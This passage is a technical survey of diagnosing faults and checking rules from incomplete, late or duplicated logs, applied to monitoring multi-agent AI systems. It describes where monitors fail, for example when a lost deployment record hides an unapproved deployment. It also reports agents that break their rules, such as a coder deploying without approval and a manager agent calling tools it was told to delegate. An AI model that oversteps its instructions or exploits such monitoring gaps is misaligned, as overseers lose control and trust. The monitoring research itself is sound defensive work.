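Hamming distance gives a lost alarm and a spurious one the same weight. In many systems one is far more common than the other, so Kliger and colleagues allow separate penalties, α for a lost alarm and β for a spurious one. For the pattern 100000, "no fault" has a penalty of β and fault A has a penalty of 2α, so A is the better match if 2α is smaller than β.

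Probabilities give a principled way to set these penalties. Let *F* be the set of faults that are present, *p*ᵢⱼ the chance that fault *i* raises alarm *j*, *l*ⱼ the chance that a real alarm *j* gets lost, and *s*ⱼ the chance of a spurious record of alarm *j*. The probability that the collector has no record of alarm *j* is

P(no record of *j* | *F*) = (1 − *s*ⱼ) × [ *l*ⱼ + (1 − *l*ⱼ) × ∏ᵢ∈F (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ) ]

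The first factor is the chance that no spurious record appears. The bracket is the chance that no real record appears, either because the system would have lost it or because the system would have delivered it but none of the faults raised the alarm. The product relies on the noisy-OR assumption that each fault has an independent chance of raising the alarm. The probability that a record exists is one minus the whole expression.

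Multiplying these probabilities over all alarms gives the chance of the observed pattern if the faults in *F* are present. Bayes' rule then ranks the fault sets by

P(*F* | alarms) ∝ P(*F*) × P(alarms | *F*)

where P(*F*) says how common that set of faults was before any alarms arrived.

To try this on the small codebook, suppose that A, B and C each have a prior probability of 1% and never occur together, that each fault always raises its alarms, and that 20% of real alarms get lost. The ranking then looks like this:

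| Explanation | 110000, spurious rate 1% | 100000, spurious rate 1% | 100000, spurious rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 6% | 96% | 20% |
| A | 78% | 3% | 67% |
| B | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| C | 16% | 1% | 13% |

With a spurious rate of 1%, fault A makes the pattern 100000 about three times as likely as no fault does, but "no fault" was 97 times as common to begin with, so it remains much more probable. If spurious alarms are a hundred times rarer, the same single alarm points to A. An operator who doesn't know the spurious rate to within a factor of a hundred therefore can't tell from this pattern whether there is a fault. The operator can also use the percentages to decide when to abstain, since 67% may be enough to start an investigation but not to shut an agent down.

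### Updating alarm by alarm

Real systems can have several faults at once. If A and C occur together, they produce the alarm pattern 111110. The nearest single-fault code is C's, so a decoder that considers only single faults picks C, treats alarm 3 as a false alarm and misses A. Bayes' rule can be used to compare sets of faults, but 30 possible faults form more than a billion sets.

Steinder and Sethi (2004), in *Probabilistic fault diagnosis in communication systems through incremental hypothesis updating*, avoid most of that work by keeping a short list of hypotheses, each of which is a set of faults. When an alarm arrives, their algorithm updates every hypothesis on the list in one of these ways:

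- If the hypothesis already contains a fault that can raise the alarm, it stays on the list. Its score goes down according to how unlikely the alarm was.
- If it doesn't, one version of the hypothesis stays as it is and treats the alarm as spurious, with its score multiplied by the spurious rate.
- Other versions add a fault that could have raised the alarm. Their scores are multiplied by that fault's prior probability, by the chance that it raises the alarm, and by the chance that the alarm is genuine.

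To keep the list of hypotheses short, the algorithm doesn't add a fault if a smaller hypothesis with the same fault already explains the alarm. It also caps the list's length by dropping the lowest-ranked hypotheses. In the tests, the cap was twice the number of possible faults.

One of their examples has three faults, with prior probabilities of 1%, 2% and 1%. Fault 1 raises alarm X with probability 0.75, and fault 2 raises it with probability 0.5. When X arrives, fault 1 scores 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 and fault 2 scores 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 43% and 57% after rescaling. Then alarm Y arrives. Fault 2 raises Y with probability 0.5, and fault 3 raises it with probability 0.75. Fault 2 explains both alarms and now scores 0.005. Fault 1 can't explain Y without fault 3, and that pair scores only 0.000056. After rescaling, fault 2 has 99% and the pair has 1%. These percentages compare only the hypotheses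 on the list, so they aren't true probabilities.

Duplicate records can distort this calculation, so the operator has to remove them first. If the collector received X twice before Y and the algorithm counted the second copy as new evidence, fault 1 would wrongly outscore fault 2, by 0.005625 to 0.005.

Late records cause a different problem, because an alarm that hasn't arrived yet looks like one that never went off. Steinder and Sethi also count missing alarms as evidence, since a fault that nearly always raises an alarm is less likely if the alarm is absent. In another of their examples, one fault raises each of two alarms with probability 0.9. When only one alarm has arrived, the absence of the other cuts that fault's score to a tenth. If the list has room for only two hypotheses, the algorithm drops this fault, which would have been the best explanation once the second alarm arrived.

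Their remedy is to ignore missing alarms at first when deciding which hypotheses to drop, then give them more weight as more alarms come in. They mention that the weight could also grow with time, which seems better suited to late records but would require someone to decide how long to wait.

### What the simulations found

Steinder and Sethi tested the algorithm on randomly generated tree-shaped networks, in which one failed link can break many end-to-end connections. They measured the detection rate (the share of real faults it found) and the false positive rate (the share of reported faults that weren't real). With no lost or spurious alarms, the algorithm found 95–99% of faults with 1–5% false positives, about as good as an exhaustive search. Within ten seconds, the exhaustive search could handle networks of only up to 15 nodes, while the incremental version could handle more than 100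 nodes.

Lost alarms did little harm. When the simulation removed 10% or 20% of alarms and the algorithm did not account for the loss, both rates got worse by at most 5 percentage points. About half of that decline came from having fewer alarms, which no model of the losses can fix. The other half came from treating lost alarms as alarms that never went off. Giving the algorithm the true loss rate could therefore recover at most 2 to 2.5 points, and at a loss rate of 20% the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

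Spurious alarms mattered much more. Steinder and Sethi tested spurious rates of 1% and 10%. An algorithm that assumed every alarm was genuine reported nonexistent faults to explain the false ones, so its false positive rate was very high. Allowing for spurious alarms fixed much of this, but in small networks with few alarms it also lowered the detection rate, because the algorithm then treated real alarms as spurious. This problem went away when each fault produced more alarms. Steinder and Sethi also report in *Probabilistic Event-Driven Fault Diagnosis Through Incremental Hypothesis Updating* that missing alarms were useful evidence, especially where the operator could observe few alarms.

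The algorithm stayed accurate even when the probability that a fault would raise an alarm was given only as unlikely, possible or likely, which is encouraging for anyone who has to estimate these probabilities by hand. But the rough values in these tests were rounded from the correct ones, and the links between faults and alarms were always right, so the paper describes its results as an upper limit.

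### Belief propagation

Networks often have chains of hidden events between a fault and its alarms, which a two-layer table leaves out. A belief network, which is a graph of events whose connections have probabilities, can include them. Steinder and Sethi (2002) used belief networks to diagnose faults with lost and spurious alarms, and found in simulations that modeling both made the diagnosis more robust.

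Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl described in a 1988 book, computes the probabilities in such a graph by passing messages between neighbors. An alarm's message to a fault contains two numbers, the probability of what was observed if the fault is present and if it is absent. Both depend on the current probabilities of the alarm's other possible causes. Each fault multiplies its prior by the messages it receives and passes its new probability to its neighbors.

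In the three-fault example, fault 1 has a probability of 43% after alarm X. When alarm Y arrives, this drops to 3%, even though fault 1 has no connection to Y. Y makes fault 2 much more likely, and fault 2 accounts for X, so there is less reason to suspect fault 1. The final probabilities are exact if the graph has no loops, but with loops they are approximate and may not converge. In Steinder and Sethi's 2004 comparison, the belief-network method was about as accurate as incremental updating but considerably slower.

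### Where the table comes from

Identifying a fault from its alarms requires knowing which alarms each fault raises. In *Rule Discovery in Telecommunication Alarm Data*, Klemettinen, Mannila and Toivonen (1999) describe acquiring that knowledge as a difficult part of building a correlation system, and they look for the rules in stored alarms. The basic idea is to find groups of alarms that often occur close together.

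Several faults may be active at once, so unrelated alarms can appear among the alarms of a sequence. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2002), in *Intelligent Search of Correlated Alarms from Database Containing Noise Data*, therefore allow up to a fixed number of extra alarms within a sequence. If the sequence is "a, then b" and the tolerance is two, their algorithm looks for b within a window of four alarms that starts at a, so "a, x, y, b" counts as an occurrence. The window is measured in alarms rather than time because alarms come in bursts.

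Zheng and colleagues found more rules when they used a larger tolerance, but a wider window also catches more coincidences, so the extra rules aren't necessarily an improvement. Their algorithm tolerates extra alarms but not missing ones. If the record of b is missing, the occurrence doesn't count, so a group that often loses an alarm may never seem frequent enough to become a rule. A rule that a and b occur together also doesn't identify the fault behind them, so an engineer or a record of past repairs still has to supply that information.

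### When the assumptions fail

All these methods choose only among faults listed in advance. Suppose a new fault raises only alarms 1 and 2. The small codebook would identify it as A with one lost alarm. An "unknown fault" entry would help, but someone would need to estimate how likely it is to raise each alarm, which is hard for a fault nobody has seen. A simpler safeguard is to abstain when even the best explanation fits poorly, but that wouldn't catch this case, because losing one alarm is ordinary.

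The formula also assumes that alarms go missing independently. Suppose the three alarms of fault A all pass through one collector that is down 10% of the time. The chance of losing all three is then one in ten, but the formula multiplies the three 10% loss rates and gives one in a thousand. Whenever all three are lost, the operator receives 000000 and concludes that nothing is wrong. Adding more alarms to the same collector wouldn't help, however well they separated the faults in theory.

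If the operator knows that the collector was down, they can set the loss rate *l*ⱼ to 1. The probability of no record is then 1 − *s*ⱼ whatever faults are present, so the missing alarm doesn't count for or against any of them. A regular "still running" signal from the collector would be enough to tell them when to do this. If the operator doesn't know whether the collector was down, they can calculate the probability of the whole pattern once for each case and average the two, weighted by how often outages happen.

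Sometimes the fault itself causes alarms to be lost. Steinder and Sethi give the example of a malfunctioning network link that drops many packets, which makes alarms sent over it more likely to be lost. Their simulations made every alarm equally likely to be lost, and they expect modeling losses to help more when the likelihood varies. The small effect of losses in their results therefore may not apply to agents that lose their unsent records when they crash.

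The most doubtful assumption for AI agents is that a fault keeps raising the same alarms. A broken cable disconnects the same devices every time, but if the planner forgets to mention the approval rule, the coder may deploy at once, ask the reviewer anyway, or stop and ask a person, and each choice leads to different alarms. This variation alone doesn't rule out the theory, since *p*ᵢⱼ can stand for how often the fault raises the alarm over many runs. But the estimate is only good if the next run resembles those runs, and a new model, prompt or tool could suddenly change how often the alarm is raised.

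Kliger and colleagues note that if the table for a network omits an alarm that a fault raises, the alarm will look spurious every time that fault occurs, so an engineer can find the pattern and correct the table. This works less well for an agent if its behavior changes before the pattern becomes clear.

Noisy-OR fits agents poorly too, because it can't represent one fault preventing another's alarm. If the coder skips the tests, an alarm for failed tests can't go off, even if the patch is broken. Steinder and Sethi outline versions in which an alarm requires several faults together or in which a fault prevents it, but using them requires knowing which version applies. Controlled experiments with known agent faults, which a later section covers, are the natural way to find out how stable the links between faults and alarms are.

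### Language-model judgments on a dependency graph

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, January 2026), a preprint from IBM, describes a more recent approach that doesn't use a fixed table. Its system, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), diagnoses failures in cloud services. EoG starts with a graph of which components depend on which, and with the components that have raised alerts. A language model judges one component at a time, and an ordinary program combines the judgments.

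For each component, the program fetches the relevant logs, metrics and other records and gives them to the model, along with messages about the component's neighbors. The model labels the component healthy, an origin of the failure, a symptom of a failure elsewhere, or undecided, and it can suggest other components to examine. If a label changes, the program notifies the component's neighbors and has the model reexamine them. A component whose label keeps flipping becomes undecided, so the process always stops. Finally, the program reports the origins that no other origin explains.

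In the paper's example, a database runs out of memory during a flash sale and at first looks like the origin of the fault. The model then detects that requests to the database had increased, and relabels the database as a symptom of the service that sent them. Messages pass back along the chain until the model reaches the front end, where the sale began. As in belief propagation, evidence about one component changes the conclusion about another. But the messages contain labels and reasons instead of probabilities, so belief propagation's guarantee of exact results on loop-free graphs doesn't apply.

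Jha and colleagues compared EoG with ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools and decide for themselves what to look at next. Both worked on 35 scenarios from ITBench, a benchmark of IT problems, with three runs of each. The ReAct agents had more tools. The scores below are F1, which combines how many of the true origins a system named with how many of the named ones were true, and they credit a system only for success in most of its runs:

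| Model | ReAct agent | EoG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

The paper reports a sevenfold average gain, but that figure depends heavily on the two models that did worst as ReAct agents. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose by about a quarter. Stronger models released since then may need the added structure less.

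Most of the gain for the weaker baselines came from having a program decide where to look. With GPT-5.1, the share of true origins found in most runs was 11.4% for the ReAct agent, 82.9% for EoG without messages between components, and 88.6% for EoG with them. A ReAct agent told to follow the same procedure by itself reached only 2.9% with GPT-5.1 and 0% with Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

In one test with some bearing on missing records, removing all the distributed traces made no statistically significant difference, according to the paper because logs, metrics and events contain much of the same information. But the test covered only 35 scenarios, so it could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. It also removed one kind of record completely, which is easier to cope with than scattered gaps in every kind. The paper's argument for correctness assumes that the relevant data exist and that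 the system can retrieve them. If EoG finds no origin, it signals its uncertainty but still ranks the most likely candidates.

All of these scenarios are failures of cloud services, and the paper includes no test on a multi-agent AI system. One of EoG's rules would probably need to change for such a system. EoG instructs the model that a component can't be the origin if nothing in it has changed, which makes sense for a service that worked yesterday and fails today after a new configuration. But the coder agent could follow the approval rule in one run and ignore it in the next with the same model, prompt and tools, and EoG would then look for the origin elsewhere.

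## Algorithms for matching incident patterns in late, repeated and missing records

Codebooks and belief networks treat alarms as a set and ignore their order. But the rule "no deployment without approval" depends on order, because an approval that comes after the deployment doesn't count. Software that checks such a rule during a run compares each incoming record with a pattern of events. One late, repeated or missing record can cause a false match or prevent a correct one.

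### Removing duplicates

A collector can remove duplicates by recording the identifiers it receives and dropping any record whose identifier it has already recorded. In the example, it would keep one of the two c4 records, which share a call identifier. If the identifiers differed, C would have called the tool twice, and R's single approval might not cover both calls.

The list can't grow forever, so the software deletes each identifier after a fixed time window. The memory needed is the arrival rate times the window length times the identifier size. OpenTelemetry identifies a span with 24 bytes, 16 for the trace and 8 for the span itself. At 1,000 records a second, a ten-minute window holds 600,000 identifiers, or about 14 megabytes before the overhead of the lookup table. A one-day window holds 86 million, or about 2 gigabytes.

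Software that keeps record identifiers for only a short time can count one action twice. Suppose it keeps them for ten minutes, and an agent loses its connection before it receives an acknowledgement and resends its records an hour later. The software no longer has their identifiers, so it treats the copies as new actions.

The opposite error is merging two real actions, which happens when the identifier isn't unique to one action. If the software identifies a record by a hash of the tool's name and arguments, two deployments of the same patch look like one. A retry can also be merged with the original call if C's software gets no reply from the deployment tool and repeats the call under the same call identifier. The tool may have run both times, in which case removing duplicates by call identifier would hide the second deployment. A span identifier usually avoids this, as long as the software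 opens a new span for every attempt.

Saving memory with a Bloom filter can also merge separate actions, because this compact table sometimes treats a new identifier as one it already holds. With an error rate of 1%, it needs about 10 bits per identifier, so the ten-minute list would fit in less than a megabyte. But the collector would discard up to 1% of genuine records, and lost records harm the approval rule more than duplicates do. Marking suspected duplicates is safer than deleting them, if storage allows.

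### Chronicles

A chronicle is a set of events with limits on the time between them. In *Situation Recognition*, Dousson, Gaborit and Ghallab (1993) describe a system that recognizes chronicles as they happen. They tested it on surveillance with several kinds of sensor.

In a chronicle for a normal deployment, C sends a patch, receives an approval within 60 seconds, and deploys at most 5 seconds after that. When the record of c2 arrives with timestamp 5.0, the recognizer opens a partial match and computes when the remaining events can happen. The approval must fall between 5.0 and 65.0, and the deployment between 5.0 and 70.0. If the approval then arrives with timestamp 9.1, the deployment must fall between 9.1 and 14.1. The deployment at 9.5 falls in that range and completes the match. If the range had passed without a deployment, the recognizer would have dropped the partial match.

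In the approved run, the record of c4 arrives before the record of c3. The deployment's timestamp implies that the approval must fall between 5.0 and 9.5. It is already 9.5, so a recognizer that makes no allowance for delay drops the match. One that allows for delays of up to 6 seconds keeps the match open, and the record of c3 completes it at 15.0. The time limits in a chronicle make it easy to calculate how long to keep a match open, if the maximum delay is known.

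Chronicles also have to be written, and *Discovering Chronicles with Numerical Time Constraints from Alarm Logs* (Dousson and Duong, 1999) presents an algorithm that extracts them from stored alarms. The algorithm first finds groups of alarms that often occur together within certain time limits, then filters the groups by how much they depend on one another. The paper reports results from a working telecommunications network. The aim was to shorten the stream of alarms that an operator has to read, and only frequent groups matter for that. The algorithm would therefore never produce a chronicle for an unauthorized deployment that happens once a year.

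### Automata

Other systems turn a pattern into an automaton, which moves from one state to another as records come in. Eugene Wu, Yanlei Diao and Shariq Rizvi took this approach in SASE, a system they published in 2006 for readings from radio tags. Their best-known pattern describes shoplifting, in which an item leaves the shelf and passes the exit without passing the checkout in between. The deployment rule has the same structure, with the approval in place of the checkout.

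A simple automaton for the rule has two states, "not approved" and "approved", and starts in "not approved". When C receives an approval, the automaton moves to "approved". A deployment in that state is allowed and returns the automaton to "not approved", so each approval covers one deployment. A deployment in "not approved" raises an alarm.

If the automaton processes the approved run in order of arrival, it raises a false alarm at 9.5, when the deployment arrives before its approval. The late approval arrives at 15.0 and moves the automaton to "approved", where it stays. If C later deploys another patch without approval, the automaton will miss that incident.

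Duplicates cause a different error. If the approval had arrived on time, the first copy of the c4 record would have moved the automaton back to "not approved", and the second would have raised a false alarm. The software therefore has to remove duplicates before it matches patterns.

### Buffering

The obvious remedy for late records is to hold each one for a fixed time and then release them in timestamp order. The table compares checking the example immediately with waiting until 2 or 6 seconds after the deployment's timestamp.

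| Time of check | Approved run | Unapproved run | State of the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | False alarm | Correct alarm | Just starting |
| 11.5 | False alarm | Correct alarm | Running for another 0.5 seconds |
| 15.5 | No alarm, correct | Correct alarm | Finished 3.5 seconds earlier |

The record of c3 arrives 5.9 seconds after its timestamp, so a 6-second wait is just long enough to give the right answer in both runs, but it is too long to stop an unauthorized deployment. An operator who needs both the right answer and the ability to stop the deployment would have to delay the action itself, for instance by having the deployment tool hold each call for 6 seconds while the check runs. That delay may be acceptable for deployments but not for every tool call in a run with hundreds.

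The operator has to use past delays to choose how long to wait for an approval record. If 99% of approval records arrive within the chosen time, about 1% of properly approved deployments will raise a false alarm. A longer wait lowers this rate but can't bring it to zero if the system also loses records.

Buffering doesn't correct clock errors either. R's clock is slow, so a pattern that requires C to send the patch before R receives it will fail even on a complete log.

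### Watermarks

A fixed wait is crude because delays vary. Stream processors, programs that compute results continuously as records arrive, often use a watermark instead. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) describes the approach Google used, which separates event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the system handles its record. Once the system estimates that all records with event times up to 9.5 have arrived, the watermark passes 9.5 and the system can check the deployment.

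Such an estimate can be wrong in either direction. The watermark may advance too early because the system can't predict when delayed records will arrive. Akidau and colleagues give the example of someone watching videos on a phone in the wilderness, whose records upload only when the phone reconnects. The watermark may also advance too slowly, because one delayed record can hold it back for the whole system. They found the estimates remarkably accurate for sources such as log files, which give the system some information about data it hasn't read yet.

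Both errors can occur in the approved run. If the system set the watermark to the lowest of the agents' latest timestamps, the watermark would never move, because P sends only one record, with timestamp 0.0. The operator would then get no verdict. A regular "still running" signal from each agent would fix this. If the system instead ignores silent agents and keeps the watermark 2 seconds behind C's latest timestamp, the watermark reaches 10.0 when c5 arrives at 12.0. The system then checks the deployment, finds no approval and raises a false alarm. The record of c3 arrives 3 seconds later, behind the watermark.

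### Taking back a verdict

Akidau and colleagues conclude that watermarks alone are not enough, and that a system should be able to give several answers for the same period. In one example, the system adds up numbers in two-minute windows. Only a 5 has arrived when the watermark passes the end of the first window, so the system reports 5. When a late 9 arrives, it reports 14.

They describe three ways to relate a later answer to an earlier one:

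- **Discarding** drops the earlier data, so the new answer covers only what has arrived since.
- **Accumulating** keeps the earlier data and produces a new answer that should overwrite the old one.
- **Accumulating and retracting** also sends an explicit cancellation of the old answer before the new one.

Discarding would be useless for the approval rule, because the system would no longer have the deployment to compare with c3 when c3 arrived. Accumulating would be enough if the only output were a status page, because "no violation" would replace "violation" at 15.0.

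Retraction is necessary when other software uses the verdict. Suppose a second program counts violations per agent and suspends an agent after three. If it receives only the corrected verdict, C's count still includes the false alarm. A cancellation lets the program subtract it. But if the false alarm was C's third violation and the program has already suspended C, the cancellation can't recover the lost time. If an operator has already reversed the deployment, somebody must deploy again. Verdicts that may be retracted are therefore better suited to notifying someone or collecting more evidence than to triggering actions that are hard to undo.

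In *The Dataflow Model Revisited* (2026), Akidau, Fernández-Moctezuma and colleagues reassess the original paper. They still think that event time is the right basis and that waiting for complete data is futile. But they now consider triggers, the settings that determine when a system outputs results, over-engineered, and think users should never have had to deal with them. Their judgment is about data analysis, where a slightly outdated figure is often good enough. In incident detection, the timing of a result determines whether anyone can still stop the action, so an operator can't leave that timing entirely to the software.

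### Why rules about absence are fragile

Compare the approval rule with a simpler one, "C must never call the delete tool". A violation of the simple rule is the presence of an event. A violation of the approval rule is a deployment together with the absence of an approval. The same defect in a log therefore has different effects on the two rules:

| Defect | Delete call, under "never delete" | Approval, under "no deployment without approval" |
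|---|---|---|
| Lost record | Missed violation | False alarm |
| Late record | Late alarm | False alarm until the record arrives |
| Spurious record | False alarm | Missed violation |
| Duplicate record | No effect | No effect, unless each approval covers only one deployment |

False alarms from lost approvals can outnumber real incidents even at a low loss rate, because approved deployments are far more common than unapproved ones. Suppose C makes 1,000 deployments, one of them without approval, and the collector loses 2% of approval records. The rule then raises about 20 false alarms and one correct alarm. The same loss rate for deletion records would make the "never delete" rule miss 2% of violations but cause no false alarms.

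A second record of the approval makes false alarms much rarer. If the rule accepts either R's record of sending the approval or C's record of receiving it, it raises a false alarm only if both are lost. If each record is independently lost 2% of the time, this happens in 0.04% of approved deployments. As with alarms that share a collector, the benefit disappears if one outage causes both losses.

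A lost deployment record has the opposite effect. The rule checks for an approval only when there is a deployment record, so an unapproved deployment whose record is lost raises no alarm.

### Monitors that can report "unknown"

A monitor with only two possible outputs has to treat a missing approval as either present or absent. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) adds a third output, "unknown", and defines exactly when it applies. The messages reporting events to the monitor may be late, out of order or lost.

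The three values combine according to a logic that Stephen Kleene introduced. "True or unknown" is true, because the unknown part can't change the result. "False or unknown" is unknown. "False and unknown" is false, and "true and unknown" is unknown.

The monitor keeps a timeline of known points and gaps. The timeline starts as one gap. When a record arrives, the monitor splits the gap at the record's timestamp. When the monitor receives information that nothing else happened in a gap, it removes the gap. Agents can provide this information by numbering their records, which reveals missing records in the same way as the counts in a vector clock.

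In the paper's notation, a version of the approval rule could read

deployed → ⧫[0, 600] approved

which says that at every deployment, C must have received an approval at some point in the previous 600 seconds. To evaluate the right-hand side, the monitor checks every point and gap in that period. A known approval makes it true. If there is no known approval but a gap remains, the answer is unknown. If there is neither an approval nor a gap, the answer is false. A gap that lies entirely outside the 600 seconds has no effect.

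Suppose C numbers its records and the monitor applies the rule to C's records alone. In the unapproved run, c2 has number 2 and the deployment has number 3, so there is no gap between them. The monitor reports a violation at 9.5, as soon as the deployment record arrives. In the approved run, the deployment has number 4, so the monitor keeps a gap between 5.0 and 9.5 and reports nothing yet. At 15.0, the record with number 3 arrives and splits the gap at 9.1. The numbers are now consecutive, so the monitor removes the remaining pieces of the gap and reports that C followed the rule.

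A single counter at C is enough for this rule, though a vector clock would also show whether C had heard from R. Without any numbers, the monitor could never remove the gap before the deployment, so the verdict in the unapproved run would stay unknown.

### What the monitor guarantees and what it costs

Basin and colleagues prove that later records that fill the gaps never change a verdict of true or false, and that the monitor reports a verdict as soon as their three-valued logic yields one. A monitor that buffers and sorts records can't guarantee such prompt reports, because it may be holding two records that already prove a violation. If no component fails and every delay is finite, every violation eventually gets a verdict. If the record of c3 never arrives, the verdict on the approved deployment stays unknown.

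The three-valued logic can return "unknown" when a person could work out the answer. Suppose the rules require C to record an approval number if R approved and a waiver number if R didn't, and C recorded neither. C broke the rules either way. But if the logs don't show whether R approved, the monitor evaluates each rule as unknown, and therefore their combination as unknown too. The monitor also gives verdicts only for moments when an event is known to have happened, so it can't flag a deployment that has no record.

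The guarantees assume that the records are true and that their timestamps give the right order. Basin and colleagues warn that limited clock accuracy may make a verdict valid only for the timestamps the monitor received. Suppose the rule relied on R's record of sending the approval, and C deployed at 9.5 but R didn't approve until 11.0. If R's slow clock stamped the approval 9.0, the monitor would wrongly report that C had followed the rule. Using C's record of receiving the approval avoids this error, because one clock then stamps both events.

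The monitor's speed tests used artificial bank logs, each 60 seconds long. One policy required a bank to report any transaction over $2,000 within three seconds, and another barred the customer from making further transactions until the bank had reported it. On a single thread of a desktop computer, the monitor could handle hundreds to thousands of out-of-order events per second, depending on the policy. A rate of 200 events per second would correspond to about three new 64-span agent runs every second, which should be enough for a small system, but a large operator would have to divide the runs among several monitors. *POLIMON* (2024) presents another tool for checking timing rules on out-of-order streams.

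Basin, Klaedtke and others had already used three truth values in 2012 for stored logs that are incomplete or disagree with each other. This applies to agents because R's log may contain an approval that C's log doesn't. Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Anupam Datta took a different approach to incomplete logs in 2011. Their auditing program checks as much of a policy as it can and returns the part it can't settle yet. For the approved run at 9.5, that part would be whether C received an approval between 5.0 and 9.5. This is more useful to an operator than "unknown" because it identifies the record to look for.

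### Aligning a log with a model

Process mining is the study of work processes, such as insurance claims, through the logs they leave. One of its main tasks is conformance checking, which compares a log with a model of how the process should go. An alignment does this by finding the cheapest set of changes that would make the two agree. Each step of an alignment is one of the following:

- A record matches the next step in the model, at no cost.
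- The model contains a step for which the log has no record, at a cost of 1.
- The log contains a record for which the model has no step, at a cost of 1.

Take a model with five events in a fixed order: C sends the patch (c2), R receives it (r1), R sends an approval (r2), C receives it (c3) and C deploys (c4). Just before 15.0, with R's slow clock corrected, the collector has c2, r1 and two copies of c4. The cheapest alignment is this:

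| Log | c2 | r1 | none | none | c4 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | c2 | r1 | r2 | c3 | c4 | none |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total cost is 3, for two missing records and one extra. In timestamp order, r1 would come before c2, so the alignment could match only one of them. It would treat the other as both extra and missing, which would raise the cost to 5.

Finding the alignment with the lowest total penalty is a shortest-path problem. Each position on the path is defined by how many of the model's five steps and how many of the four records the alignment has used so far, so there are only 6 × 5 = 30 possible positions. When agents work in parallel, the model allows many orders of events, and the number of positions can grow exponentially.

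Both runs have the same log at this point and therefore the same alignment, so an operator can't tell from the alignment whether the collector lost the approval records or C skipped the approval. An operator who used alignments to repair logs automatically would add approval records to the log of a run in which C skipped the approval.

Probabilities can help choose between the two readings, as they did for lost and false alarms in a codebook. Suppose C skips the approval once in 1,000 deployments, and the collector loses each record independently with a probability of 10%. The chance that a deployment was approved but both approval records were lost is then about 1%, ten times the chance that C skipped the approval. At a loss rate of 1%, the chance of losing both records falls to 0.01%, and a skipped approval is ten times as likely as lost records. But if the collector always loses the two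 records together, the chance of losing both is 1% even at this lower rate, and lost records are again the likelier explanation. An alignment can include such estimates if the penalty for each change is the negative logarithm of its probability, since the alignment with the lowest total penalty is then the most probable one.

### Hypothesizing missed attacks

Missing records cause a similar problem in computer security. An intrusion detection system raises alerts about suspicious activity, and analysis software links the alerts to reconstruct the whole attack. If the detector misses one step, the reconstruction splits into unconnected pieces. *Hypothesizing and reasoning about attacks missed by intrusion detection systems* (Ning and Xu, 2004) describes ways to infer the missing steps.

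Their approach describes each type of attack by its prerequisites and consequences. Suppose the detector reports that an attacker scanned a server, and later that the same attacker installed a program there that requires administrator rights. The two alerts share an attacker and a target, which suggests that they belong together, but the scan can't lead directly to the installation because it reveals which services are running without giving anyone administrator rights. The software therefore looks for known attacks that fit in between, such as exploiting a flaw in a running service to gain those rights.

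The software also infers the details of the missing attack. It must have had the same source and target, happened between the two alerts, and used the port of the vulnerable service. An analyst can then search the raw network records for such a connection. The hypothesis is wrong if there was none and more plausible if there was one, although several different attacks may fit.

For the deployment, the missing step would be an approval from R to C, sent after R received the patch and before C deployed. This hypothesis is useful because an operator could check it against a separate source of evidence, the records of the message server that carries the agents' messages. The operator would find a message at 9.0 in the approved run and none in the unapproved run.

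However, the deployment alone doesn't show that approval was given, because C can deploy without it even though the rule forbids this. The installation, by contrast, is strong evidence of a step that provided administrator rights, because an attacker can't install the program without them. The deployment would show approval if the deployment tool refused every call without a valid approval code that only R could issue. For agent logs, the method therefore suits technical prerequisites, such as passwords and access codes, but not rules that an agent can break.

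### Methods tested on agent logs

Chronicles, watermarks, Basin's monitor and the search for missed attacks all predate today's agents. The evidence for them comes from sensors, telephone networks, data processing at Google, artificial bank logs and intrusion alerts. Researchers have applied related methods to agents, namely process discovery, which derives a model from logs, and automatic checks of tool-call records against rules.

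In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) built a calculator system from three agents. A manager was supposed to delegate work, a decomposer to split a formula into steps, and a calculator to carry out the steps with arithmetic tools. They ran the system 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. They turned the logs into a table with one row per tool call, listing the agent, tool, time and run number. From this table, they derived one graph of how often calls followed each other and another of which calls depended on which.

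The graphs showed two unexpected behaviors. The calculator agent sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses because the language model had added parentheses to the formula, which has none. In most runs, the manager also called the arithmetic tools directly, despite instructions to delegate and not to call tools. To prevent this, the authors gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools.

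The manager's behavior shows why a discovered model should not be treated as a standard of correct conduct. The manager broke its instructions in most of the runs, so a model discovered from those logs would include the violation as the normal path. Aligning the runs with that model would then mark the ones in which the manager obeyed as unusual. The written rules have to come from a source other than the logs.

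Fournier and colleagues gave a language model the instructions and a description of one branching point to find out where the instructions allowed a choice between paths. At this point, after a division, either the calculator or the manager called the addition tool. The model matched this to an instruction to do division before addition. Fournier and colleagues point out that this instruction explains the order of operations but not why the agent making the call varied.

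They also give formulas for how many runs such an analysis needs. To estimate the share *p* of runs that take a certain branch, with a margin of error *E* and 95% confidence, the number of runs must be at least

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

For a branch that half the runs take and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 385 runs. With 290 runs, the margin is almost 6 points. The chance of observing a rare branch at least once is above 95% if (1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05. With 290 runs, this holds for branches that occur in about 1% of runs or more. Observing a violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs with the same probability would require almost 3,000 runs.

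These formulas assume that the logs are complete, and lost records can add branches that no run took. If 290 approved deployments each had a 2% chance of losing the approval record, about six of them would look like deployments without approval. The discovered model would then include that path, and a later check against the model would accept a real violation. Removing rare branches from the model would solve this but would also remove real violations that someone ought to investigate.

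*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies process mining to the logs of an access-control system in which an orchestrator consults two checking agents. It then groups runs by the text of their final answers. Of 98 answers, 58 formed one group, 37 another, and three matched no other answer. The paper treats those three as negligible. This makes sense for improving a system's typical behavior, but an operator looking for incidents should probably read them first.

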